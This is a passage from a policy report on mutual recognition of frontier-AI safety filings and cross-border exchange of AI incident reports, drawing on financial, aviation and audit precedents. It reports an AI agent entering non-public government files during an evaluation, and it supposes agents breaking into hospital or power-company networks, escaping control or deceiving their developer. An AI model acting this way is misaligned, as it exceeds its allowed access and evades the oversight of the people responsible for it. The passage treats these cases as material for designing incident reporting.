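In July 2013 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the European Commission announced a "path forward" for deferring to each other's rules. That December the CFTC granted the EU and five other jurisdictions substituted compliance for some of its requirements. In October 2014 the European Commission declared the clearing-house rules of Australia, Hong Kong, Japan and Singapore equivalent to its own, but left out the United States.

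The main dispute was about margin. American clearing houses held enough margin to cover one day of price movements, and European rules required enough for two. But the Americans collected margin on every customer's position separately, while European clearing houses could offset one customer's position against another's. Neither rule was stricter in every case. Suppose, for example, that prices could move by $1,000 per contract in one day and by about $1,414 in two (risk grows roughly with the square root of time). One of a broker's customers has bought 100 contracts, another has sold 80, and the broker has bought 100 for itself.

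| | American method | European method |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' positions | 180 × $1,000 = $180,000 | 20 × $1,414 = $28,280 |
| Broker's own position | 100 × $1,000 = $100,000 | 100 × $1,414 = $141,400 |

The American method collected far more from customers and less from brokers. In a settlement on 10 February 2016, the EU accepted the American method for customers but required American clearing houses that wanted recognition to collect two days' margin on brokers' own positions. The CFTC agreed to let European clearing houses meet some American requirements by following EU law. Both sides issued formal decisions in March.

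Both also had reasons to settle. Without recognition, European banks would have had to hold much more capital against trades cleared in Chicago, and the EU had postponed this penalty several times to protect them. Clearing houses in London, which was then in the EU, wanted easier terms for their American business.

### What made recognition possible

Similar rules helped in all three cases, but similarity doesn't explain the outcomes. In 2008, American and Australian officials thought their rules were close enough, but the arrangement still came to nothing. The Americans and Europeans started from the same G20 promise but argued for years. They settled when they compared the results of their rules and each side conceded where its own method was weaker.

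Trusted enforcement mattered more in the Canadian case. The SEC knew that Canadian officials read prospectuses before approving them, and it kept American anti-fraud law in place as a safeguard. It would have struggled to defend relying on a foreign supervisor in 2009, when Congress was asking why the agency's own supervision had failed.

Market interests were never equal, but each successful arrangement gave both sides something. Three cases are too few to show which condition matters most, but they suggest that regulators should put an arrangement into published rules quickly, before the officials who trust each other leave.

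Frontier AI meets these conditions unevenly. Different laws require similar documents but define incidents differently. Authorities have hardly begun to enforce the laws, so there is not yet a record of careful checking. Most of the developers are American, so a foreign government that offers to recognise American filings gets little in return for its own companies. It could ask for something else, such as copies of the reports or joint testing.

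### Clauses in the American state laws

California's SB 53 already allows a form of substituted compliance, but only for incident reporting and only with federal rules. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard meets the state's reporting duty as long as it complies, and violates California law if it doesn't. The office must cancel the designation if the federal standard no longer qualifies.

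The federal rule need not require any report to California, so the state could lose a direct source of warnings. The office may want to arrange for copies of reports from the federal government before it designates anything. The clause also doesn't help a developer that has reported to the EU, because the office cannot designate the EU's AI Act or its Code of Practice.

A designation by California would not bind New York or Illinois. Each state would have to accept the federal standard under its own law. Their laws are similar enough to make this easy, although the RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, used different tests from California's. It defined large developers as those that spent more than $100 million on training computation, set the threshold for critical harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, and prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable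 risk of such harm.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The early 2026 amendments adopted California's revenue test, its figure of 50 people and much of its wording on safety frameworks, and removed the ban on release. The requirement for third-party audits had already been removed. CSIS reports that it met fierce opposition, and that developers now only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. New York kept its 72-hour deadline and added an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers.

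New York gave up some of its stricter rules to make it easier to comply with both its law and California's. Other states have also copied California. A Utah bill, HB 286, used California's 10²⁶ threshold and $500 million revenue test, along with a 15-day reporting deadline, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). It died in the state Senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed".

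### The FRONTIER Act

A single federal law would give foreign regulators one set of American rules to assess. The leading proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Its duties, as set out in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), increase with a developer's size:

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over the past 36 months | Main duties |
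|---|---|---|
| Any that trains a model above 10²⁶ operations | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million; at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework; register; pay for a yearly audit; report risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion; at least $10 billion spent | Also hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether its safeguards are adequate, with a report at least every six months |

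Reports would go to a new Under Secretary in the Commerce Department, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days at first and then for renewable 90-day periods.

The bill is stricter than the state laws in two ways. It counts loss of control and stolen weights as incidents even without a death or injury, so a developer whose agents escaped and harmed nobody would still have to report within 72 hours. Its size test also covers young companies. A developer that earned $60 million over three years and spent $1.2 billion on AI would count as large under the bill but not in California.

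One weakness is that the Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so only Congress could respond if training became more efficient.

**Pre-emption.** A US federal statute can pre-empt state laws, meaning that states may no longer enforce them. The three-year pre-emption that many people attribute to the FRONTIER Act comes from an earlier text, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released as a discussion draft in June. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that the draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into 11 bills, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). At a Washington event on 1 December, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia criticised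 the three-year provision as part of the FRONTIER Act, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July is narrower but has no end date. It would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that put "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. California could argue that duties already in force aren't "new". But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, so the sponsors plainly meant to cover those duties too.

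The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a House vote in December, but the Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Trahan began to rewrite the bill without him. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would override only weaker state laws, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Trahan published a summary on 19 November but had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before the new session opens in January must be reintroduced. None of the three panellists at the 1 December event expected a comprehensive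 law soon, and two doubted that one would pass within a year.

Lawyers call Trahan's new approach "floor pre-emption", because the federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws survive. This creates an equivalence problem inside one country. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective. Suppose a state requires a report within 24 hours, but only after a death, while the federal law allows 72 hours and covers harmless escapes. The state law has a shorter deadline but covers fewer incidents. A court that compared only deadlines would keep the state law, but one that compared the number of reports might strike it down. Congress could avoid this by having officials compare the laws one provision at a time.

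The industry's case for a single national rule is mostly about cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the group's assumptions and covers state AI laws of every kind, so it shows little about the cost of sending three similar safety reports to three states.

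### Certify jurisdictions

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and co-authors, proposes another way to reduce the number of assessments. An international organisation would certify jurisdictions rather than companies or models. It would check whether a state had adopted and was enforcing agreed minimum rules, and each state would go on regulating its own developers. To give governments a reason to seek certification, member states would refuse to import products that depend on AI from uncertified jurisdictions. Member states could also stop selling advanced chips to those jurisdictions.

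If 20 jurisdictions each signed an agreement with every other, they would need 190 agreements (20 × 19 ÷ 2) and 380 assessments, since each side has to assess the other. With a shared organisation, they would need one arrangement and 20 assessments.

These figures overstate the problem for frontier AI, because two countries without frontier developers have no filings to exchange. If only three of the 20 countries have such developers, each of those three needs an assessment from the other 19, which makes 57 assessments. That is still a lot of repeated work, which three shared assessments would replace.

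The US Federal Aviation Administration already does something similar when it rates how well other governments supervise their airlines. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico, and until September 2023 Mexican airlines could keep their existing American flights but not add new ones. The downgrade put pressure on the Mexican government to improve its inspections, but it also penalised careful airlines for their regulator's failings. Jurisdictional certification would do the same to a careful developer in a badly governed country.

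The import ban is the least realistic part of the proposal. The United States has no federal reporting law to certify, and few governments would cut their hospitals and companies off from American models for that reason. A milder version would be easier to start, in which governments could accept filings from developers in certified jurisdictions with a short annex and demand full local filings from everyone else. Developers would save work if their government qualified, and nobody would lose access to a product.

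### A short equivalence test

A regulator could decide how to treat a foreign filing by asking the six questions in this table. In the table's example, the European AI Office is deciding whether filings made in California could replace the ones it requires. The developer is Californian, has signed the EU's Code of Practice, has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and has revenue above $500 million.

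| Question | EU–California answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does home law bind this developer for this model? | Yes, though it would not for a model between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations | Pass |
| Does the filing contain what the host needs? | Partly; the EU expects a fuller model report in confidence | Annex |
| Does home law cover every incident that the host's law covers? | No; it omits most damage to infrastructure and property, and violations of rights | Fail |
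| Would the report arrive in time? | Not always; California normally allows 15 days, the Code as few as two | Fail |
| Would the host receive it? | Only if the developer sends a copy | Annex |
| Does the home authority check filings and punish false ones? | California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but has little record under this law | Unproven |

The regulator should not accept another jurisdiction's filing if it fails on one of the six questions, even if it passes on the other five. For example, if Californian reports replaced European ones, the AI Office would receive no report in the Lyon case where the hospital permanently loses its system but no patient suffers.

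The AI Office could reasonably accept the Californian safety framework and model report, with an annex for the details they lack, and still require developers to send it incident reports directly. It could do this informally, by letting developers attach the Californian documents to their European filing. Full equivalence would probably need new legislation, because the AI Act has no equivalence clause like the one in the EU's derivatives law.

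The answers change if California is the host. European incident deadlines are mostly as short as California's or shorter, and the EU covers most of the harms that California does. But if a model deceived its developer without harming anyone, the developer might have to report the incident in California and not in the EU. The EU also has no general counterpart to California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger, and it lets developers keep much of their framework private. In any case, SB 53 gives state officials no power to accept a European filing. Each side could accept parts of the other's paperwork, but neither is ready for mutual recognition.

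### How recognition fails

A host can recognise rules that turn out to be weak, or strong rules that nobody enforces. Under European law, the Icelandic bank Landsbanki could take deposits in Britain and the Netherlands through branches that Iceland mainly supervised. Its Icesave accounts attracted more than 400,000 savers there with high interest rates. When the bank collapsed in October 2008, Iceland's deposit insurance fund was far too small to repay them. The British and Dutch governments compensated the savers and spent years recovering the money. Iceland's banking rules were largely the same as other European countries', so a host comparing legal texts would have found little wrong. It could have learned more by asking how many supervisors Iceland had and how large its banks had grown.

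A small country might offer AI developers a lenient regulator whose approval other countries have agreed to accept. Host regulators can guard against this by re-examining a sample of recognised filings each year, and by looking closely when a developer moves its legal headquarters but not its engineers.

A host can also withdraw recognition for reasons unrelated to the other jurisdiction's rules. In December 2017 the European Commission recognised Swiss stock exchanges for only one year, and tied any extension to progress on a broader treaty between Switzerland and the EU. It granted six more months and then let recognition lapse on 30 June 2019, although Swiss exchange rules had not weakened. Switzerland responded by barring EU exchanges from trading Swiss shares, and much of that trading moved to Zurich.

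The United States and the EU have enough disputes over trade and technology that AI filings could become a bargaining chip in the same way. They could agree to withdraw recognition only after a year's notice and only for a failure on the published test, but a government in a serious dispute might ignore both promises. An annex would limit the damage if recognition ended. In the example of the 50 questions, a developer that had been sending ten answers would have to write 40 more. One that had relied on full equivalence would have to write all 50, possibly without anyone left on its staff who knew the local law.

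## Exchange confidential incident reports between governments

When a developer reports an incident in its home jurisdiction, people in other countries may be at risk from the same model. Regulators in those countries will learn of the incident only if the developer or the home government shares the report with them. Securities regulators routinely exchange this kind of information under a 2002 agreement. For AI, governments so far have a proposal from Singapore and an unfinished channel between the United States and China.

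### From the first report to the reply

Suppose that during a test, a Californian developer's agent gets into a hospital's booking system through an unknown flaw in the software. Norwegian hospitals use the same software, but several people have to do their part before a Norwegian official can protect those hospitals.

Governments can exchange an incident report only if the developer first tells an authority. Some developers will do so voluntarily, but a legal duty matters most when the news is embarrassing. None of the three American state laws would clearly cover this intrusion, because nobody was hurt.

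The report then has to reach an office that can talk to foreign governments. A Californian report would probably have to pass through a federal agency as well as the state's emergency office. If a warning passes through five offices and each takes two days, it arrives after ten days, even though no single office was especially slow.

Someone in the home government now has to decide whether to tell Norway about the incident. The threshold for doing so should be higher than the one for reporting at home. A domestic regulator can look for patterns in 200 reports a year, but a Norwegian duty officer who received all 200 would soon stop reading them. A sensible test is whether the receiving country could act on the news, because people there use the model or the faulty software, or because officials there might mistake the event for an attack.

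The report explains how to break into a hospital, so the sender needs an encrypted channel and a way to confirm who is receiving it. Both offices should test the channel regularly. Otherwise, they may discover during an emergency that the only person with the password has retired.

The sender will also want limits on what Norway does with the report, such as a promise not to give it to a rival company. Members of the Frontier Model Forum accepted similar limits in a 2025 agreement, which lets a company use what it learns only for listed safety and security purposes, including detecting threats, testing models and fixing weaknesses in its own systems.

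Finally, Norway warns its hospitals and replies. If it finds that intruders had already used the flaw at two hospitals, the developer learns from the reply that somebody else knew about it. Replying also matters because a sender who never hears back has little reason to hurry with the next warning.

### IOSCO's memorandum

After 11 September 2001, investigators in several countries checked whether anyone had traded shares with advance knowledge of the attacks. The American commission on the attacks later found no evidence of this. Securities regulators already had many bilateral arrangements for sharing information, but the terms varied, and many pairs of countries had none. IOSCO set up a team in October 2001, and in May 2002 it adopted a multilateral memorandum with the same terms for every signatory. Like any agreement between agencies, the memorandum cannot override domestic law.

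Each applicant therefore has to prove its powers before it can sign. It answers a questionnaire, citing the law behind each power, and officials from other members check the answers. The applicant must be able to obtain records for a foreign regulator and hand them over, and bank secrecy laws must not prevent this. It can't refuse to help on the grounds that the conduct under investigation would be legal at home. A similar rule would be valuable for AI. It would stop an official in Sacramento from turning down a request from Brussels just because Californian law defines incidents more narrowly.

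The recipient may use the information for the purpose stated in its request and for related enforcement, including criminal prosecutions. It needs the sender's consent for any other use. If a court or another body demands the material, the recipient must tell the sender before complying and claim any legal exemption that applies. A regulator may refuse to help on grounds such as "essential national interest", but must give reasons.

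The required records have close equivalents for an AI incident:

| What a securities regulator must be able to obtain | Equivalent for an AI incident |
|---|---|
| Time, price and size of a trade, and the broker who handled it | Logs of the agent's actions, with times |
| Money moving through the bank accounts involved | Network traffic to and from the agent |
| Who owns or controls the account | Who gave the agent its task, and which version of the model it used |
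| A statement from a person who knows about the trade | A statement from the engineers or the customer |

Few AI authorities currently have the powers to pass such a test. If governments adopted it now, the European AI Office might be the exchange's only initial member.

### Why the entry test changed national laws

IOSCO had the same difficulty at the start and dealt with it by keeping two lists. Regulators with all the required powers went on the first and could use the memorandum. Regulators lacking some powers could go on the second by committing to ask their legislatures for them. In 2005 IOSCO told its members to be on one list or the other by January 2010. It later restricted the role of members that still hadn't signed and put them on a public watch list.

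This let a regulator make a precise request to its finance ministry. It could say that it needed the power to obtain bank records for foreign investigators, and that the country would stay on the second list until it had this power. Many regulators had probably wanted more powers anyway. The request also became more persuasive each year, because as more countries joined the memorandum, those outside it missed out on more help.

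By the early 2020s, the memorandum had more than 120 signatories. Requests for help between signatories rose from about 500 in 2006 to more than 3,000 in 2015. These counts don't measure how useful the answers were, but *Regulatory Cooperation and Foreign Portfolio Investment* (2020), by Mark Lang, Mark Maffett and co-authors, found that foreign investment increased after regulators joined, which suggests that investors valued the exchange. The new laws can't be attributed to the test alone, because the International Monetary Fund and the Financial Action Task Force were also pressing many of the same governments to open up bank records at the time.

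In 2016 IOSCO added an enhanced version that requires regulators to have further powers, such as obtaining telephone and internet records. Far fewer have qualified for it. AI officials could also start with a standard that a determined government can meet within a few years and raise it later.

### Fraud and strategic technology

When regulators in two countries pursue an insider trader, they usually want the same outcome, because the trader is working for himself and not for a government. Last year's brokerage records also have no military use. Most countries with a stock market sometimes request help and sometimes provide it, so a regulator that ignores requests can expect slow answers to its own.

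An AI incident report is more sensitive. A report that explains how an AI agent broke into one hospital's systems also shows readers how to break into others. It may reveal what an unreleased model can do and how well its developer guards it. Countries without frontier developers would also rarely have reports to send in return. Governments might then cite "essential national interest" to withhold reports so often that they would share only trivial incidents.

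Securities regulators share information mainly on request, when an investigator already suspects someone and asks for the records. An AI exchange would depend on information that governments volunteer, because a hospital in Oslo that uses an AI model can't ask about a flaw it doesn't know exists. Signatories to the information-sharing agreement of the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) also promise reasonable efforts to volunteer useful information, but IOSCO's figures cover requests and don't show how often signatories do this.

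A government can withhold the most dangerous details of an incident and still help the recipient. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggests that the United States and China might start with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). After an intrusion by an AI agent, the first message could give only the dates, the software involved and the network addresses the agent used. The recipient could search its own logs for those addresses without learning how the agent got in. If it found anything, it could ask for more.

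### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a government website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI was running an internal training and evaluation exercise at the time and reported no evidence that the agent had reached the records of individual patients or clients. OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

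A reporting deadline that starts at discovery could have shortened only the last part of this delay. The length of that part depends on which day in August OpenAI found out, so the table gives the shortest and longest possible lengths.

| | Discovery on 1 August | Discovery on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| From intrusion to discovery | 44 days | 74 days |
| From discovery to notice | 40 days | 10 days |
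| Notice under a 72-hour deadline | 4 August, 37 days sooner | 3 September, 7 days sooner |
| Notice under a 15-day deadline | 16 August, 25 days sooner | No change |

In either case, more than half of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew anything was wrong, and only better detection could have shortened that part of the delay. If the company had noticed the intrusion on the day it happened and then taken as long as it did to tell Australia, the notice would have arrived between 28 June and 28 July. With a 72-hour deadline but no better detection, the notice would have arrived on 4 August at the earliest.

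Same-day detection is a lot to ask, but a developer could review the logs of every agent with internet access once a week. With a weekly review and a 72-hour reporting deadline, Canberra would have received the notice by 28 June. A law could require such a review, or start the reporting period when a careful developer would have noticed the problem. Australian officials might also have found the intrusion in their own logs if someone had told them where to look.

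A deadline doesn't help if the law doesn't cover the event, and neither California's law nor the EU's clearly covers an intrusion in Australia that injured nobody. OpenAI told the affected government directly, without going through the U.S. government. If the agent had found a flaw that exposed health websites in ten countries, the company would have had to identify the countries and find the right office in each.

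The Frontier Model Forum objects that short deadlines can force companies to report before they understand what went wrong. Some of the time between discovery and 10 September presumably went on finding out which files the agent had opened. Regulators can address this objection by asking for a brief early warning first and a fuller report later. The EU's main cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month of the notification. An early warning of "our agent entered your system on 18 June, and we are still investigating" would have been enough for Australian officials to preserve their logs.

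### Singapore's pilot

On 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed that willing countries and organisations start a small pilot for reporting AI incidents, including near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. He was speaking at an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission. The leaders of Finland and Norway hosted the meeting after their September call for oversight.

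Participants would first agree on incident categories and what information to share, then work out how to collect and exchange it securely. They would consider a wider framework only after finding the practical problems. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, Wong said that most safety information about frontier models comes from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models also see serious failures. A hospital that catches an AI agent changing a prescription before anyone takes the drug may have no legal duty to report it and no one to report it to.

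The main argument for recording near misses is that harm depends partly on luck. If one intrusion in fifty injures somebody, a register of injuries will include only one of those fifty, and officials may already have missed 49 chances to learn from the same fault. Wong's model was aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. The Frontier Model Forum prefers voluntary channels for near misses, partly because a broad legal duty could overwhelm officials with trivial reports. That worry is reasonable, and a pilot program is a cheap way to find out how many reports arrive.

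The Medicare intrusion shows that people can disagree about what counts as a near miss. It was a completed break-in for the Australian government, but only a near miss for patients if OpenAI is right that the agent didn't reach their records. The pilot's categories should therefore count entry into someone else's system as an incident, whatever the intruder found there.

Wong's proposal does not specify who would run the pilot or what would protect the information. The participants could settle both in a short memorandum. This would give signatories of the Paris Call a specific agreement to join, since they have so far only recognised the value of sharing timely incident information. After a year, the participants could judge the pilot by how often one country's report had led another to find or prevent a problem. If this had never happened after hundreds of reports, they should change the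 categories or end the pilot.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials first met for formal talks on AI risk in Geneva in 2024. The Los Angeles Times reported in May 2026 that, according to people who attended, the Chinese side dismissed the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the Chinese regarded any American proposal for limits as a trap. By May 2026, both governments were worried enough about the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model that officials were again discussing an emergency channel.

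The United States and China agreed in September to create an incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House said the channel was for "SI incidents", using Trump's term "super intelligence", while the Chinese text said "AI incidents". If American officials ever read "super intelligence" as covering only the most advanced systems, the two governments would have different views of which incidents the channel covers.

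The best reason for having the channel is that an accident can look like an attack. Suppose AI agents from an American laboratory enter a Chinese electricity company's network. The company sees an intrusion from American addresses, but the developer's logs, which could show that nobody ordered it, are in California. Washington can tell Beijing it was an accident, but a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. The claim is easier to believe if Washington also names the addresses and says when the activity will stop, and the company then sees it stop on time. Honest warnings about smaller incidents in earlier months would also help.

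Experts who spoke to VOA proposed different thresholds. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group expected one trigger to be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. Chan expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An event like the Medicare intrusion would meet the first threshold but not the second. Triolo's threshold is better for preventing misunderstandings, because the Chinese electricity company would want an explanation for an intrusion even if it hadn't caused a blackout.

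Triolo also said that both countries first need domestic systems that make large AI companies report serious incidents, which the United States lacks at the federal level. The channel would then need technical staff. So far, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who also run the trade talks, have led the dialogue. They can get a decision from their presidents quickly, but neither office is an obvious place to analyse an AI agent's logs at short notice.

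Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account said they promised to cooperate more on AI, while the American side had not yet published its own account, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The next day Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails", but gave no details of their content or timing (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). When an NBC interviewer asked what minimum safeguards would involve, he said that he and Xi had not gone into definitions, according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. Bessent reported an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA found that it appeared in no written statement.

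The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that officials had planned a separate session of the AI dialogue for 27 November. It is unclear from public reports whether that session took place. As of early December, no threshold for what counts as an incident and no staffing plan had emerged from the Shenzhen meeting, so the channel is best regarded as agreed but not yet built.

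Rivalry between the US and China makes the channel useful but also fragile. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The day after the meeting, Bessent said America's lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. An American official who shares Bessent's view will be slow to accept that the next intrusion from China was an accident.

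Triolo thought an incident channel could stay useful when tensions are high, if it protects sensitive information. But in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Technical staff who exchange a test message every week might be more likely to answer, since answering wouldn't be a political decision.

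### How long to keep a report secret

Bank supervisors have a special reason for secrecy, because bad news about a bank can start a run on it. A warning about an AI model seldom makes the model itself more dangerous. The main risk is that attackers will copy what the warning describes, and this risk falls once people have installed a fix. Governments therefore have less reason to keep AI incident reports secret for years than bank reports.

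Governments can publish protective advice long before they publish the report. They can tell hospitals to disconnect a scheduling program without naming the developer or explaining the flaw. Security researchers put a time limit on secrecy. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before it publishes the details. Governments could set a similar limit for shared reports and require an official to justify any extension in writing. Some dangers can't be repaired, such as the theft of a model that can help make a pathogen. In those cases, officials could disclose the theft but keep the method secret indefinitely.

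IOSCO's consent rule would be too strict for emergencies. If Norway needed California's permission before it could warn hospitals, patients could be harmed while officials waited. An AI memorandum should let the recipient issue protective advice at once, without naming its source, and require consent only for releasing the report.

The recipient's own laws can also defeat a promise of confidentiality. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but that exemption doesn't apply in another country, where a journalist could request the same report from the receiving government. Before sending a report, the home authority needs to know whether the other country's law lets officials refuse such requests. This check would be a sensible addition to an AI entry test.

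### Protecting people who report

NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, even if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which enforces the rules, later learns of the violation in another way. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA removes names before it shares the reports. The system works partly because pilots report to NASA, which cannot punish them, rather than to the FAA, which can take away their licences.

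IOSCO's memorandum does nearly the opposite, since regulators exchange information under it largely to prosecute people. If AI officials used one exchange for both purposes, companies would treat every near miss as possible evidence against them and ask their lawyers before reporting it. A pilot like Singapore's could avoid this by sending near-miss reports to a body that cannot punish companies and leaving reports of actual harm to the regulators.

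Too much protection would let a company escape responsibility by confessing first. A developer that had ignored warnings for months could report the resulting break-in just before the press did and claim immunity. Legislators can avoid this by protecting the report but not the conduct it describes. A 2022 US law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure bars regulators from taking enforcement action based solely on a company's report, but they can still investigate the incident and use evidence they gather independently.

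That approach is harder to apply across borders. An Australian regulator with a protected American report might have no power to demand the developer's logs, and so no independent evidence. It would need help from an American authority, as securities regulators get from each other under IOSCO's memorandum. Without that help, Australia would learn how the intrusion happened but be unable to hold anyone responsible.

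## Check compliance and respond when a country refuses

A regulator that receives an incident report from abroad has to decide how far to trust it. The developer's home country may never have put the agreed rule into law, or may have passed the law without hiring anyone to enforce it. The home regulator may also be doing its job while the developer deceives it. Each fault needs its own check, and a government that confuses them may punish a developer for its home country's failings.

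| Question | Method | What the reviewers examine | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the country adopt the rule? | Legal review | Statutes and regulations | A good law that nobody applies |
| Does its regulator enforce the rule? | Peer review by foreign supervisors | Staff numbers, case files, follow-up questions, penalties | A developer that fools a competent regulator |
| Did the developer tell the truth? | Audit or inspection | Logs, test records, staff, the model itself | Events that nobody recorded |

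Legal review is the cheapest way to check compliance, and the Basel Committee's graded reviews are a model for it. Inspection causes the most conflict because it can involve foreign officials reading a company's records on another state's territory. The United States and China argued for years over this kind of inspection.

### American inspectors and Chinese auditors

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, let pass. In 2000 Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, so a strict audit could have cost Andersen a valuable client. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. The Act covers any firm that audits a company listed in the United States. An accounting firm in Beijing with a client on the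 New York Stock Exchange therefore had to register with the board and let inspectors read its working papers, the records of what it had checked.

China objected that the papers might contain state secrets and that foreign officials had no right to investigate on Chinese soil. Auditors could not obey both countries, because Chinese rules issued in 2009 required them to keep the papers in mainland China. From March 2020, China's securities law also prohibited anyone from giving such documents to foreign regulators without official approval.

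In December 2012 the SEC brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the big accounting firms for refusing to hand over papers on clients suspected of fraud. In January 2014 a judge at the agency ordered four of them suspended for six months. The firms appealed, and a year later they settled for $500,000 each and agreed on a procedure for future requests. The settlement helped with individual investigations, but routine inspections remained blocked. In December 2021 the PCAOB formally declared that the Chinese authorities' position prevented it from inspecting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong (PCAOB 2021). The PCAOB had never managed a full inspection of a mainland firm, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Designates China and Hong Kong Unavailable for Audit Investigations*.

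By then Congress had lost patience. In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that staff had invented about 2.2 billion yuan (roughly $310 million) of sales. The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law that December, required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the board could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. The 2021 declaration started the count, so the first bans could have come in 2024. About 200 companies were at risk, according to Accounting Today's *Top PCAOB audit watchdog issues fresh warning on China inspections*.

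The two governments reached an agreement on 26 August 2022. The Accountant reported that the board alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, and Compliance Week's *‘A step in the process’* quotes the board's chair as promising "no loopholes and no exceptions". But China's securities regulator said that under the deal the Americans would receive papers through Chinese officials, who would also take part in interviews.

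The board tested the agreement before accepting it. According to National Law Review, its staff worked in Hong Kong from September to November 2022 and inspected KPMG Huazhen and PwC's Hong Kong firm. TMTPost reports that they saw complete working papers, kept the information they needed and questioned the auditors directly. Winston & Strawn's *PCAOB Resets the Clock on Delisting for China-Based Companies* (2023) explains that the board withdrew its earlier finding on 15 December, which reset the delisting clock. Congress then shortened the time before delisting from three years to two.

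The first inspection reports, in May 2023, covered eight audits. In seven of them (all four at KPMG Huazhen and three of four at PwC), the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion. This doesn't prove that the clients' accounts were false. Inspectors also pick risky audits on purpose, and eight is a small sample. Still, the rate of such failures across all the firms the board inspected in 2022 was about 40 per cent. In November 2023 the board fined three Chinese firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to PCAOB's *All International Updates*. Most of the money came from two PwC firms whose staff had shared answers to internal training tests.

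Access has continued, but the board must reassess it at least once a year. The board had no adverse finding in effect at the end of 2025, as PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* shows. In October 2026 its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, watched inspections in Shanghai and met Chinese officials in Beijing. Washington was stepping up its scrutiny of the agreement at the time, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). The cooperation still depends on full access, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026).

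### Why the threat worked

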